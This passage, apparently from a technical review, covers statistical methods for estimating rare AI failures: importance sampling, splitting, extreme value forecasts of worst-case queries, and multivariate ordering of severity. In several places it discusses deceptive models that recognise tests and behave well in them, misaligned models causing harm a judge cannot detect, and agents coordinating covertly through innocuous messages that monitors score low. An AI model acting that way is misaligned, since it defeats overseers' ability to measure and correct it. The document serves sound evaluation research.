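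The indicator can also be another model's verdict instead of a simple formula. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that writes buggy code. The evaluator asks GPT-4 whether the code contains any bugs and counts a failure if the reply ends in "YES". One could define a structural failure in the same way, by giving a judge the records of all the agents and asking whether they show a joint plan that nobody assigned.

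The method is hard to apply in practice because its guiding score must rise as a case gets closer to the failure. Otherwise, the method cannot distinguish a near miss from an ordinary case. A combination lock has no such score, because it stays shut whether one digit is wrong or four. If the only available score is the failure indicator itself, the first level of splitting is already the failure, and the method reduces to ordinary sampling.

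Some structural failures do develop gradually, so a score can track progress toward them. In the Hugging Face incident, the number of agents on the message board would have been a natural score. But a score like that is higher for groups that communicate more, so agents that coordinated through a few innocuous messages would score low even as they approached the failure.

Importance sampling has an additional problem with groups, because the weight of a case is the product of the weights of all its parts. Suppose each agent's weight varies independently, with a variance of 0.1 around an average of 1. For a group of k agents, the variance of the product is

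$$1.1^k-1,$$

which is 1.6 for ten agents and about 13,800 for a hundred. A few groups with enormous weights would then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations with several turns, where the weights multiply in the same way, but their experiments cover only single questions.

### A second way to fail

A method can also estimate the probability of some failures precisely while missing others. In the five-word example, suppose the model also fails when all five words are "blue", and "blue" has the same one-in-ten chance as "red". The true probability of failure is then 2 in 100,000. But Q makes "red" more common and every other word less common, so an all-blue input comes up only once in about 1.9 million draws from Q.

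A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no all-blue input and will give an estimate near 1 in 100,000, with the same apparent error of 18% as before. The results would not show that half of the failures are missing. If an all-blue input did appear, its weight would be about 19, and the estimate would jump to 1.9%, nearly a thousand times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because these errors average out, but only over millions of repetitions.

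Splitting can go wrong in the same way. For example, an agent might destroy a customer's files either by running a series of increasingly reckless commands or by running one routine synchronisation command with the folders in the wrong order. An evaluator who scores each run by its number of reckless commands will discard the careful runs at the first level, including those one step away from the synchronisation mistake. If that mistake is nine times as common as the reckless route, the estimate will usually be a tenth of the true value. Repeating the procedure with the same score will usually give the same wrong answer.

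A learned score doesn't remove this danger, since it measures closeness to failures that somebody has already collected. Steering has a similar limitation. In their main experiment, Angell and colleagues use it to weaken refusals, which makes a model more likely to give harmful answers it would normally refuse to give. Writing code with a subtle security flaw may involve no refusal, in which case weakening refusals might not make such code more common.

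Blending the original model back in keeps every answer possible, but some answers can still become too rare to sample. With an equal blend at every token, a 20-token passage would be about a million times rarer than in the original model if the steered copy avoided every token in it. Trying several unrelated scores is a sensible check, but it helps only if one of them leads to the missing failures.

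### The judge sets the limit

All of these methods estimate how often the indicator gives a 1, which may differ from how often the failure happens. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. A perfect estimator would give about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high, and more samples would make that figure more precise without correcting it. The estimate can also be too low if the judge misses failures. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways that their judge wouldn't detect.

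The judge could be a weaker model that its developers already trust. It would miss harm too sophisticated for it to understand, but it could still be useful if the stronger model sometimes makes mistakes that the judge can detect. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar argument about a burglar who tampers with a vault's sensors. Even a very skilled burglar might get caught one time in a trillion, so a method that could estimate such tiny probabilities might reveal the tampering through the rare clumsy attempts. A weak judge could then detect more harm, provided that clumsy and skilful tampering come from the same underlying tendency, but it would still pass a model that never made a detectable mistake.

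### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling has to produce actual failures, so its estimates can be no better than its search for them. Wu and Hilton note that this search is essentially red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave. If a model recognised tests and behaved well in them, the search might find nothing. The Alignment Research Center argues that evaluators should instead look inside the model for structure that would cause a catastrophe under some conditions, even if no one can find an input that creates those conditions.

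The estimate might not have to be very accurate, because evaluators would need only to tell a harmless model from a deceptive one. The Center argues that a harmless model would almost never take a complex catastrophic action by accident, while a deceptive one would sometimes do so on purpose.

In its illustration, a detector calls an action catastrophic if 20 internal features are all active at once. If each is active one time in a hundred, the estimate is

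$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40}.$$

This again assumes that the features are independent. If a single cause always switched on all 20 together, the probability would be 1 in 100.

The approach has made progress on simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how often an internal value would exceed a threshold in networks with random weights, without running any inputs through them. They started from a formula for the input distribution and worked out, layer by layer, the averages of the internal values, how the values vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

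Ordinary sampling could have tested 5,695 inputs with about the same amount of computing, so it is nearly useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The calculation's error stayed under 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million, a hundred times smaller. Its advantage shrank in deeper networks, and its most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

A serious objection is that estimating such probabilities may be intractable in general. A method that could always distinguish a tiny probability from zero could also determine whether a logical circuit can ever output a 1, which is a known hard problem in computer science. The Alignment Research Center replies that estimates could reduce the risk without being accurate in every case.

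Wu and Hilton's example in favour of extrapolation also shows how it can fail. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of the string's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶ or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Now suppose someone designed a model to fail only when its input produces one particular string, and chose that string by scrambling a request that users make once in a million times. The same reasoning would still give 10⁻⁷⁷, but the true probability of failure would be at least 10⁻⁶.

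Training also selects a network's weights for a purpose, so an estimate that treats them as random can go wrong in a similar way. Wu and colleagues think that handling trained or deliberately designed networks will probably require access to the process that produced them, and they leave both cases as open problems.

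## Can a small test predict the worst failure at deployment scale?

Importance sampling can estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one question in a test set. A developer preparing a release must also consider the questions users will ask later. Jones and colleagues offer a way to forecast the worst of 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000. They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to choose the height of a sea wall when their records cover less time than the usual gap between the floods it must hold back.

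### The largest of many values

Suppose a case scores above x with probability e⁻ˣ. The highest score among n independent cases is at most ln n + x only if all n scores are. For large n, the probability of this is

$$\left(1-\frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-e^{-x}}.$$

The right-hand side is the *Gumbel distribution*. Increasing the number of cases, n, shifts the distribution of the highest score upward without changing its spread. Each tenfold increase shifts it by ln 10, or about 2.3.

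Many other distributions lead to the Gumbel form. There are only two alternatives, because a maximum can be taken in stages. The highest of 10,000 values, for example, is also the highest of 100 maxima, each from a group of 100. So if the distribution of the maximum settles into a fixed shape as samples grow, the maximum of several draws from that shape must have the same shape, apart from a shift or a stretch. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, only three families have this property.

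| Form | Upper tail of the original values | What ten times as many cases do to the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Thins out exponentially, or nearly so | Add a roughly fixed amount |
| Fréchet | Thins out more slowly, as a power of the value | Multiply it by a roughly fixed factor |
| Weibull | Stops at an upper limit | Divide its distance from the limit by a roughly fixed factor |

The steps are only roughly equal. In a bell curve, which belongs to the Gumbel group, one case in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The corresponding values for one case in 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. The steps shrink from 0.76 to 0.63 to 0.55, so a forecast that assumes equal steps will be accurate over one factor of ten but less accurate over three.

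S(x) is the share of cases that score above x. Jones and colleagues assume that ln S(x) falls along a straight line once x is high enough.

### From a test set to a forecast

The method starts with each query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has drawn 100 refusals in a row may still have a p of one in 10,000, so p can distinguish risky queries from safe ones before anything has gone wrong. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

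$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

This score is about −2.63 when p is one in a million, −2.22 when p is one in 10,000 and 0.37 when p is one half. It rises without limit as p approaches 1, so a probability forecast from a line in ψ can never exceed 1.

They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with language model training. When developers train models with more computing power, the logarithm of the models' prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but its fit still has to be checked against data.

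Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Then

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b \;\Rightarrow\; -\ln n=a\,Q(n)+b \;\Rightarrow\; Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. (Their paper prints the last formula with −b instead of +b, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

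Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the eight between them lie on the same line. About one query in 1,000 should exceed the highest score, and about one in 100 the tenth highest. This gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For a deployment of 100,000 queries,

$$Q=-\frac{11.51-19.52}{-5.68}\approx-1.41,\qquad p=e^{-e^{1.41}}\approx 0.017.$$

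So the worst query in deployment should trigger the behaviour about once in 60 tries, even though no query in the test triggered it more than once in 10,000. The misprinted sign would give a forecast of 99.6%.

p rises from 10⁻⁶ for the tenth highest query to 10⁻⁴ for the highest, so making the query ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more such steps take it to −2.67 and then −1.78, which gives a p of about 0.017.

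The same line gives the share of queries that produce the behaviour at least half the time, which in this example is one in 2.4 billion. A third forecast is the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one answer. It can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

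### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to get a model to reveal how to make or handle the substance. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic built them from. These 2024 models are now several generations old.

For most of the forecasts, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas estimating the chance of any harmful answer requires many samples. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means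 a factor of ten:

| Queries in the test | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| All sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,500. A developer who makes a single forecast doesn't know which group it belongs to.

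The line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Overestimating is the safer error, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. The line's advantage was larger when predicting the share of queries above a given risk, where its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was 3.7.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring real harm. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. The forecast correctly predicted three quarters of the cases in which the highest elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50%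 in deployment.

In this version, a query with no failures in 100 answers has an estimated p of zero and a score of minus infinity. For some substances, fewer than ten queries had produced any failure, which left too few points to fit the line, so the researchers had to sample 500 answers per query. The method can forecast a failure rate from queries that rarely fail, but it needs either some observed failures or another way to calculate the probability of failure.

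Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. For single questions, the line's predictions of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined ten questions to measure a broader trait, the average error was 0.07 for the line and 0.06 for the baseline. The test also measured only the model's answers to a questionnaire, and a model that chooses an action there may not take it in practice.

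### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out why such forecasts go wrong. Apart from a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others, they show that

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual highest score}=\text{rank term}+\text{curvature term}-\text{occupancy term}.$$

The *rank term* is sampling noise, and it usually makes the forecast too high. The method plots the highest of 1,000 test scores as if one query in 1,001 would exceed it. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, closer to one in 1,780, so the fitted line rises too steeply. With a line fitted to ten points and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecast is too high on average by as much as if the deployment size had been overestimated by a factor of 4.6. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw so few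 underestimates.

A different rule for plotting the points can remove the bias but not the scatter. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, with 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, a typical error after the correction would still be equivalent to misjudging the deployment's size by a factor of about 14.

The *curvature term* appears when the tail isn't straight. For the bell curve above, a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values predicts 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26. If scores instead climb faster as queries get rarer, the forecast will be too low.

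The *occupancy term* appears when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of this kind. The chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains none is

$$0.9999^{1{,}000}\approx 0.905.$$

A deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten of the rare kind, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 22,000. If each of these rare queries draws the behaviour 40% of the time and the common queries behave as in the earlier example, the forecast worst-query risk will be 1.7%, while the true risk will be 40%. In nine tests out of ten, the scores don't reveal the problem, because they are exactly what they would be if the rare kind didn't exist.

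A test of about 30,000 queries would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such failure. Even then, a single high score among the ten fitted points could greatly change the line's slope in either direction.

Underestimates also occur with real users' queries. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

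Underestimation alone doesn't show whether the cause is a curved tail or a kind of prompt missing from the test. But all of Jones and colleagues' queries for a given substance came from one model following one set of instructions, while real prompts come from many people with different aims. The straight line may work better on their queries than on real prompts.

### Training a model to fail predictably

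A forecaster who sees only common queries cannot do better if those queries carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment". They use the test to forecast the highest deployment scores, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

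A model can also become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In an early version of the training, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. To discourage this, the main method lets a task's score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

One of the two main experiments was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. The other used an agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and each test had only 96 layouts. The table gives the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords and new layouts:

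| Approach | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, with no change to the model | below 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk (in the grid, to raise reward) | below 6 | 15 |
| Ordinary training plus correction | below 6 | 26 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for an accurate forecast plus correction | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, ordinary training and forecast training both cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so forecast training improved the forecast without sacrificing safety. In the grid, forecast training helped more than ordinary training only after the correction. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of forecast training that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

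These results are promising for failures that someone has already found. The training sets contained strong attacks and trapped layouts, and the new passwords and layouts were of the same kinds. A developer who doesn't know about a rare kind of query can't add it to the training set on purpose, and it will appear there by chance only if the set is very large.

Training against a score can also make the score a less reliable predictor of failures. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the score missed 170 of these leaks (44%) because they came after the first token. Reassuringly, there were no leaks after training.

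### Realistic queries and rare ones

The forecast assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment queries from the others. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 before any training. Attackers who change their methods after release would create a similar mismatch.

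OpenAI built the tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) from a uniform sample of real traffic. The estimated rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates after release. For six of nine categories of forbidden content, the estimates were better than those from deliberately challenging prompts. The paper also reports a constant bias in the estimates, which a high correlation does not rule out. Because the method relies on counting occurrences, it becomes less precise as a behaviour gets rarer.

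Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead use subset simulation to reach rare behaviour directly, so they don't have to assume a straight tail. Their method can work with as few as 200 queries and needs no access to the model's internals. But their prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution built from a second model's vocabulary. Changing the second model changes the probabilities, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as estimates of what users will see.

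Each of their behaviours is also easy to measure on a single scale. They measure overlong output by the number of tokens and repetition by the share of repeated phrases. A search can try to increase either number.

### Failures that are not on the line

Extending the line assumes that large failures continue the pattern of small ones on the same score. Suppose a developer scores every message between agents for how suspicious it looks. The highest scores might come from clumsy messages, and the line might predict the score of the clumsiest message in a million quite well. But if a group of agents coordinated through routine status updates, their messages would not be among the high scores, and the forecast would not account for them.

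This is a harder problem than a test that lacks one kind of query. A larger test would have exposed the strong attacks in the password game, because they scored high as soon as they entered the sample. But if covert coordination keeps every message's score low, the line will look the same however many messages the developer collects.

The developer could score whole groups instead. The forecast, like importance sampling, needs no severity scale, and its "query" can be the starting conditions for a team of agents. The developer would run each team many times and count the runs in which a judge found coordination. Running 1,000 sets of starting conditions 100 times each, with ten agents per team, takes a million agent runs. At least ten of the 1,000 sets must produce some coordination, or there won't be enough points to fit the line.

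Even that forecast would treat a larger deployment as more teams of the same kind. Agents with separate tasks can also form new groups, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, and a line fitted to isolated teams of ten does not account for this.

### Better scores and live monitoring

The forecast can work again with a score that rises before the failure happens. For single questions, Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any harmful answer instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. Parulekar and Liu suggest using their splitting estimates in the same way.

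Angell and colleagues tested this on 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. They used 30% of the 7,725 queries to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions agreed well with the outcomes. However, the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and the random split put rewordings of the same questions in both. The experiment supports the new score, but forecasting for a deployment a thousand times larger than the test, or for an unfamiliar kind of question, would be much harder.

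Jones and colleagues propose that developers keep measuring the tail after release. A developer could take live queries, sample extra answers to each, and refit the line as higher scores arrive. In the earlier example, the first query of the rare kind would arrive after about 10,000 queries on average. Its one live answer would be harmless 60% of the time, so a developer who only counted incidents would probably miss it. Sampling 100 more answers to that query would reveal its 40% failure rate.

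Sampling 100 extra answers to every query would take about a hundred times as much compute as running the model normally. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to rank among the highest, which would avoid much of the extra compute. The warning would also come only after release. That may be acceptable for offensive replies, which a developer can patch after seeing a few, but not for a failure whose first occurrence is a catastrophe. For covert coordination, live monitoring would help only if the score rose when the agents' actions became linked, and a score for single messages might never do that.

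## What changes when severity has several dimensions?

Forecasting from the highest scores assumes that someone can put the cases in order. With one score per case, this is trivial. Now suppose a judge rates three failures of an AI agent from 0 to 10 on three dimensions:

| Failure | Immediate damage | Irreversibility | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

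Failure A might be an agent openly taking a busy website offline for an hour, and failure B an agent quietly altering a few invoices. B is worse than a third failure, C, on every dimension, but ranking A against B requires deciding how much concealment matters relative to damage.

With equal weights, B ranks above A, with an average of 4.7 against 4.0. With a weight of 0.6 for damage and 0.2 for each of the other two dimensions, A ranks above B, with 6.0 against 4.0. If irreversibility and concealment split the remaining weight equally, the order switches when damage gets 40% of the total. The weights therefore determine which cases count as the tail, and changing them may change which ten cases are used to fit a line to the ten highest scores.

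Even with equal weights, the ranking can depend on how the scores are scaled. Squaring every score leaves the order on each dimension unchanged, but the equal-weight totals become 86 for A and 82 for B, which puts A first. Averaging makes sense only if a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale and on every dimension, and this is rarely guaranteed for a judge's ratings.

### Four ways to order cases

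Barnett (1976), in *The Ordering of Multivariate Data*, sorted the statistical methods for this problem into four families.

| Ordering | How it works | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Rank the cases on each dimension separately | A is worst on damage, B on the other two |
| Reduced | Turn each case into one number, such as a weighted average or a distance from the typical case | Depends on the formula |
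| Partial | Sort the cases into layers and leave those within a layer unranked | A and B in the outer layer, C in the next |
| Conditional | Rank on one dimension and use the others only to break ties | A, B, C if damage comes first; B, C, A if concealment does |

Marginal ranking, which ranks each dimension separately, avoids the choice of weights but doesn't give an overall order. *Center-Outward Distribution Functions, Quantiles, Ranks, and Signs in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (2018) describes it as bypassing the ordering problem. It can also mislead, because combining the worst values from each dimension gives (9, 3, 8), a failure that never happened. Valle, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology*, describe the same problem in image processing, where some filters create "false colours" that were not in the original picture.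 A safety report that lists only the worst result on each dimension can lead readers to imagine a single failure with all of them.

Valle and colleagues treat several orderings as voters and look for a consensus. If each dimension had one vote, B would beat A by two to one, but B's one-point lead on irreversibility would count as much as A's six-point lead on damage. Majority votes can also form a cycle. For example, (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 3), which beats (1, 3, 2), which beats (3, 2, 1). One remedy is to choose the order that conflicts least with the votes. Finding that order takes too much computation when there are many cases, so Valle and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it.

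It is also possible to define a tail without ranking every pair. Belloni and Winkler (2011), in *On multivariate quantiles under partial orders*, compare each case x only with those that are at least as bad on every dimension or no worse on any. The position of x among these comparable cases is

$$\tau_x=\Pr(X \preceq x \mid X \text{ is comparable with } x),$$

where X is a randomly drawn case and X ≼ x means that X is no worse than x on any dimension. Suppose that, out of 10,000 transcripts, one is at least as bad as 1,900 (counting itself), less bad than 100, and not comparable with the other 8,000. Its τ is 1,900/2,000, or 0.95. It belongs to the worst 5% of the transcripts that anyone can compare with it, which are only 20% of the total.

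Squaring the scores doesn't change τ, because τ depends only on order. The weakness is that comparisons become scarce as dimensions are added. For d independent dimensions without ties, two random cases are comparable with probability

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^d,$$

which is 25% for three dimensions and 0.2% for ten. Real dimensions of harm probably tend to rise together, which would help, but a judge with a long list of separate scales could still leave most pairs unranked.

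### Size and direction

Multivariate extreme value theory takes a different approach. It describes which dimensions become extreme together, and an evaluator doesn't have to say how much each one matters. Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *Sparse Representation of Multivariate Extremes with Applications to Anomaly Detection*, begin by putting all the dimensions on a common scale of rarity. If F_j(x) is the share of cases that score no higher than x on dimension j, the standardised value is

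$$V_j=\frac{1}{1-F_j(X_j)}.$$

A damage score that one case in 1,000 exceeds becomes 1,000, whether the original units were dollars, hours or a judge's points.

The next step separates the size of an extreme from its direction:

$$R=\max_j V_j,\qquad \Theta=\frac{(V_1,\dots,V_d)}{R}.$$

Two failures with standardised values of (1,000, 20, 2) and (1,000, 800, 2) for damage, irreversibility and concealment both have size 1,000. Their directions are (1, 0.02, 0.002) and (1, 0.8, 0.002), so the first is extreme only in damage, while the second is extreme in both damage and irreversibility.

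The *angular measure* describes how often each direction occurs among the very largest cases. The theory's main assumption, *regular variation*, is that this pattern settles down as the size grows. Size and direction then become independent, and an extreme of any given kind becomes ten times rarer when it is ten times larger. If A is a set of extreme cases, and tA is the same set moved t times further out, then

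$$\Pr(V\in tA)\approx\frac{\mu(A)}{t},$$

where μ(A) is a constant that the evaluator estimates from the cases already seen. This plays the role of the straight line in one-dimensional extrapolation. There is one important difference. In one dimension, the largest values can follow only three families of curves, but the ways in which several dimensions can become extreme together don't fit any finite list of parameters. The evaluator has to learn the pattern from data, and extreme data are scarce.

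### When two harms coincide

For two dimensions, a single number summarises much of the pattern. The *tail dependence coefficient* is the chance that a case is extreme on one dimension given that it is extreme on the other, in the limit as "extreme" becomes rarer:

$$\chi=\lim_{q\to0}\frac{\Pr(\text{both values are in their worst share } q)}{q}.$$

Suppose serious damage and serious concealment each occur in 1% of runs. If they are independent, both occur in 0.01% of runs. If the coefficient is 0.3, both occur in about 0.3% of runs, or 30 times as often. The ratio grows as the harms become rarer. For harms that each occur once in 10,000 runs, independence implies that both occur once in 100 million runs, while a coefficient of 0.3 implies about once in 33,000, or 3,000 times as often. A developer who multiplied the two probabilities would therefore greatly underestimate how often both harms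 occur together.

The same coefficient can be calculated from the chance that at least one of the harms occurs. If each has a 1% chance and they coincide in 0.3% of runs, at least one occurs in 1.7% of runs. Goix and colleagues use a function that divides this chance by each harm's 1% chance, which gives 1.7. The coefficient is 2 minus 1.7, or 0.3.

To estimate the coefficient from 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator could list the worst 100 on each dimension. If 30 transcripts appear on both lists, the estimate is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.05. The actual error could be larger than this suggests, because the coefficient is a limit and the data may not be close to it.

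If two scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, about 13% of the cases in the worst 1% on one are also in the worst 1% on the other. For the worst 0.01%, the overlap is only about 2%, and it approaches zero as the cutoff becomes more extreme. An evaluator who assumed the overlap stayed at 13% would overestimate the rate of cases in the worst 0.01% on both scores about sixfold. Underestimating the overlap is more dangerous, and it can happen because scores with little overall correlation can still become extreme together.

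### Searching for unusual combinations

With more than two dimensions, an evaluator wants to know which groups of them become extreme together. Three dimensions form seven possible groups, counting each dimension on its own, and 50 form more than 10¹⁵. Goix and colleagues expect only a few groups to matter in practice, most of them small.

They checked this on 58,585 measurements of wave direction at 50 locations in the North Sea, counting an unusual direction as extreme. The extreme measurements contained 858 groups of locations, and 64 remained after they removed the rarest. The low count alone proves little, because so few measurements could cover only a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁵ possible groups. Groups of ten locations or fewer accounted for 93% of the extremes, which is stronger evidence.

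Their algorithm, DAMEX, learns which groups are normal among extreme cases and then looks for exceptions. With a million training cases and the standard settings, it works as follows:

1. Replace each score with its standardised value V.
2. Keep every case that is among the 1,000 highest on at least one dimension, which means a V of at least 1,000.
3. In each of these cases, treat a dimension as large if its V is above 10, which puts it in the top tenth. The large dimensions form the case's group.
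4. Count the cases in each group and divide by 1,000. This gives the group's weight.
5. Score a new extreme case by dividing its group's weight by its size R. A lower score is more abnormal.

Suppose 900 training cases were extreme in damage alone, and three combined damage with concealment. Two new failures arrive, both of size 2,000. The one with damage alone scores 0.9/2,000 = 0.00045, and the one that combines damage with concealment scores 0.003/2,000 = 0.0000015. The second score is 300 times lower, although the largest value in each case is equally rare. (An optional step sets the weights of the rarest groups to zero, which would make the second score zero.)

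Goix and colleagues compared DAMEX with isolation forest, a standard detector that flags cases that are easy to separate from the rest. They trained both on normal data and tested them only on extreme cases. The table gives the AUROC. The tolerance sets how high a value has to be to count as large in step 3.

| Data (number of dimensions) | Isolation forest | DAMEX, tolerance 0.01 | DAMEX, tolerance 0.1 |
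|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle (9) | 0.957 | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Forest cover (54) | 0.667 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Network attacks, "SA" (41) | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.964 |
| Network attacks, "SF" (4) | 0.134 | 0.988 | 0.101 |
| Network attacks, "http" (3) | 0.561 | 0.981 | 0.971 |

With the standard tolerance, DAMEX performed best on all five datasets. But on the SF data, loosening the tolerance changed its performance from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing. Goix and colleagues suggest that the attacks may form a cluster, which the looser tolerance places in a group that looks normal. They recommend using labelled examples, where available, to choose the settings. A new kind of AI failure probably won't have labelled examples, and the fallback is to look for a range of settings over which the results stay stable.

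Chiapino, Clémençon and colleagues (2019), in *A Multivariate Extreme Value Theory Approach to Anomaly Clustering and Visualization*, use the groups to sort anomalies into types. Their model gives each extreme case a probability of belonging to each type, and treats two cases as similar if they probably belong to the same type. They applied it to monitoring data from a fleet of aircraft. With AI transcripts, the same approach could show a developer whether the most damaging failures tend to be the concealed ones, or whether damage and concealment are separate problems that need separate fixes.

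### How much the theory guarantees

An evaluator never knows the true distribution of each score and has to estimate it from ranks, which adds error to the estimate for every direction. Clémençon, Jalalzai and colleagues (2021) proved bounds on the total error, including this added error, in *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications*. Earlier analyses of the detection methods they study had treated the distributions as known.

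*Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026) reviews these results. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of cases kept as extreme. In the example above, k is 1,000 for a million transcripts, so the estimate is about as precise as a survey of 1,000. As with the bell curve, real extremes are not infinitely extreme, and this adds a bias that the error bounds often leave out. Keeping more cases reduces the random error but generally increases the bias.

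Their review also covers a detector that doesn't use groups. It finds the smallest set of directions that contains, say, 95% of the extremes, then flags any large case whose direction lies outside that set. The error bound applies only to directions in which no dimension is close to zero relative to the largest, so it wouldn't cover a failure that was extreme in damage and ordinary in everything else.

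The theory assumes continuous scores, but judges of AI transcripts often give whole numbers. If 2% of transcripts get 10 out of 10 for damage, each has a standardised value of only 50. With a million transcripts and the standard settings, none of them would reach the cutoff of 1,000 on damage. The evaluator would need a finer scale or a second round of judging to separate the tied transcripts.

Standardising also removes information about how harmful a failure is, leaving only how rare it is. The most damaging transcript in 1,000 gets the same value whether it records the loss of a draft or of a hospital database. DAMEX can identify an unusual combination, but someone still has to decide whether that combination is harmful.

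### Failures with no extreme value

All of these methods require someone to name the dimensions in advance, and the extreme value methods also require at least one large value in each case. They would therefore miss agents that coordinated through routine status updates, as would a forecast from single-message scores. If each update got middling scores on every dimension, its standardised values would be about 2, and DAMEX would discard it in step 2. Goix and colleagues intend the algorithm only for extreme cases and advise pairing it with an ordinary anomaly detector for the rest.

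An evaluator who scored whole teams could add a dimension for how closely the members' actions match, and a coordinated team might have an extreme score on it. The hard part would then be measuring how agents' actions depend on each other, and the method would still work only for forms of coordination that someone thought to measure.

### Does severity have to be one number?

A good argument for a single scale is that a developer eventually has to decide whether to release a model and which faults to fix first. Choosing to fix A before B treats A as at least as urgent, even if no one has written down the weights.

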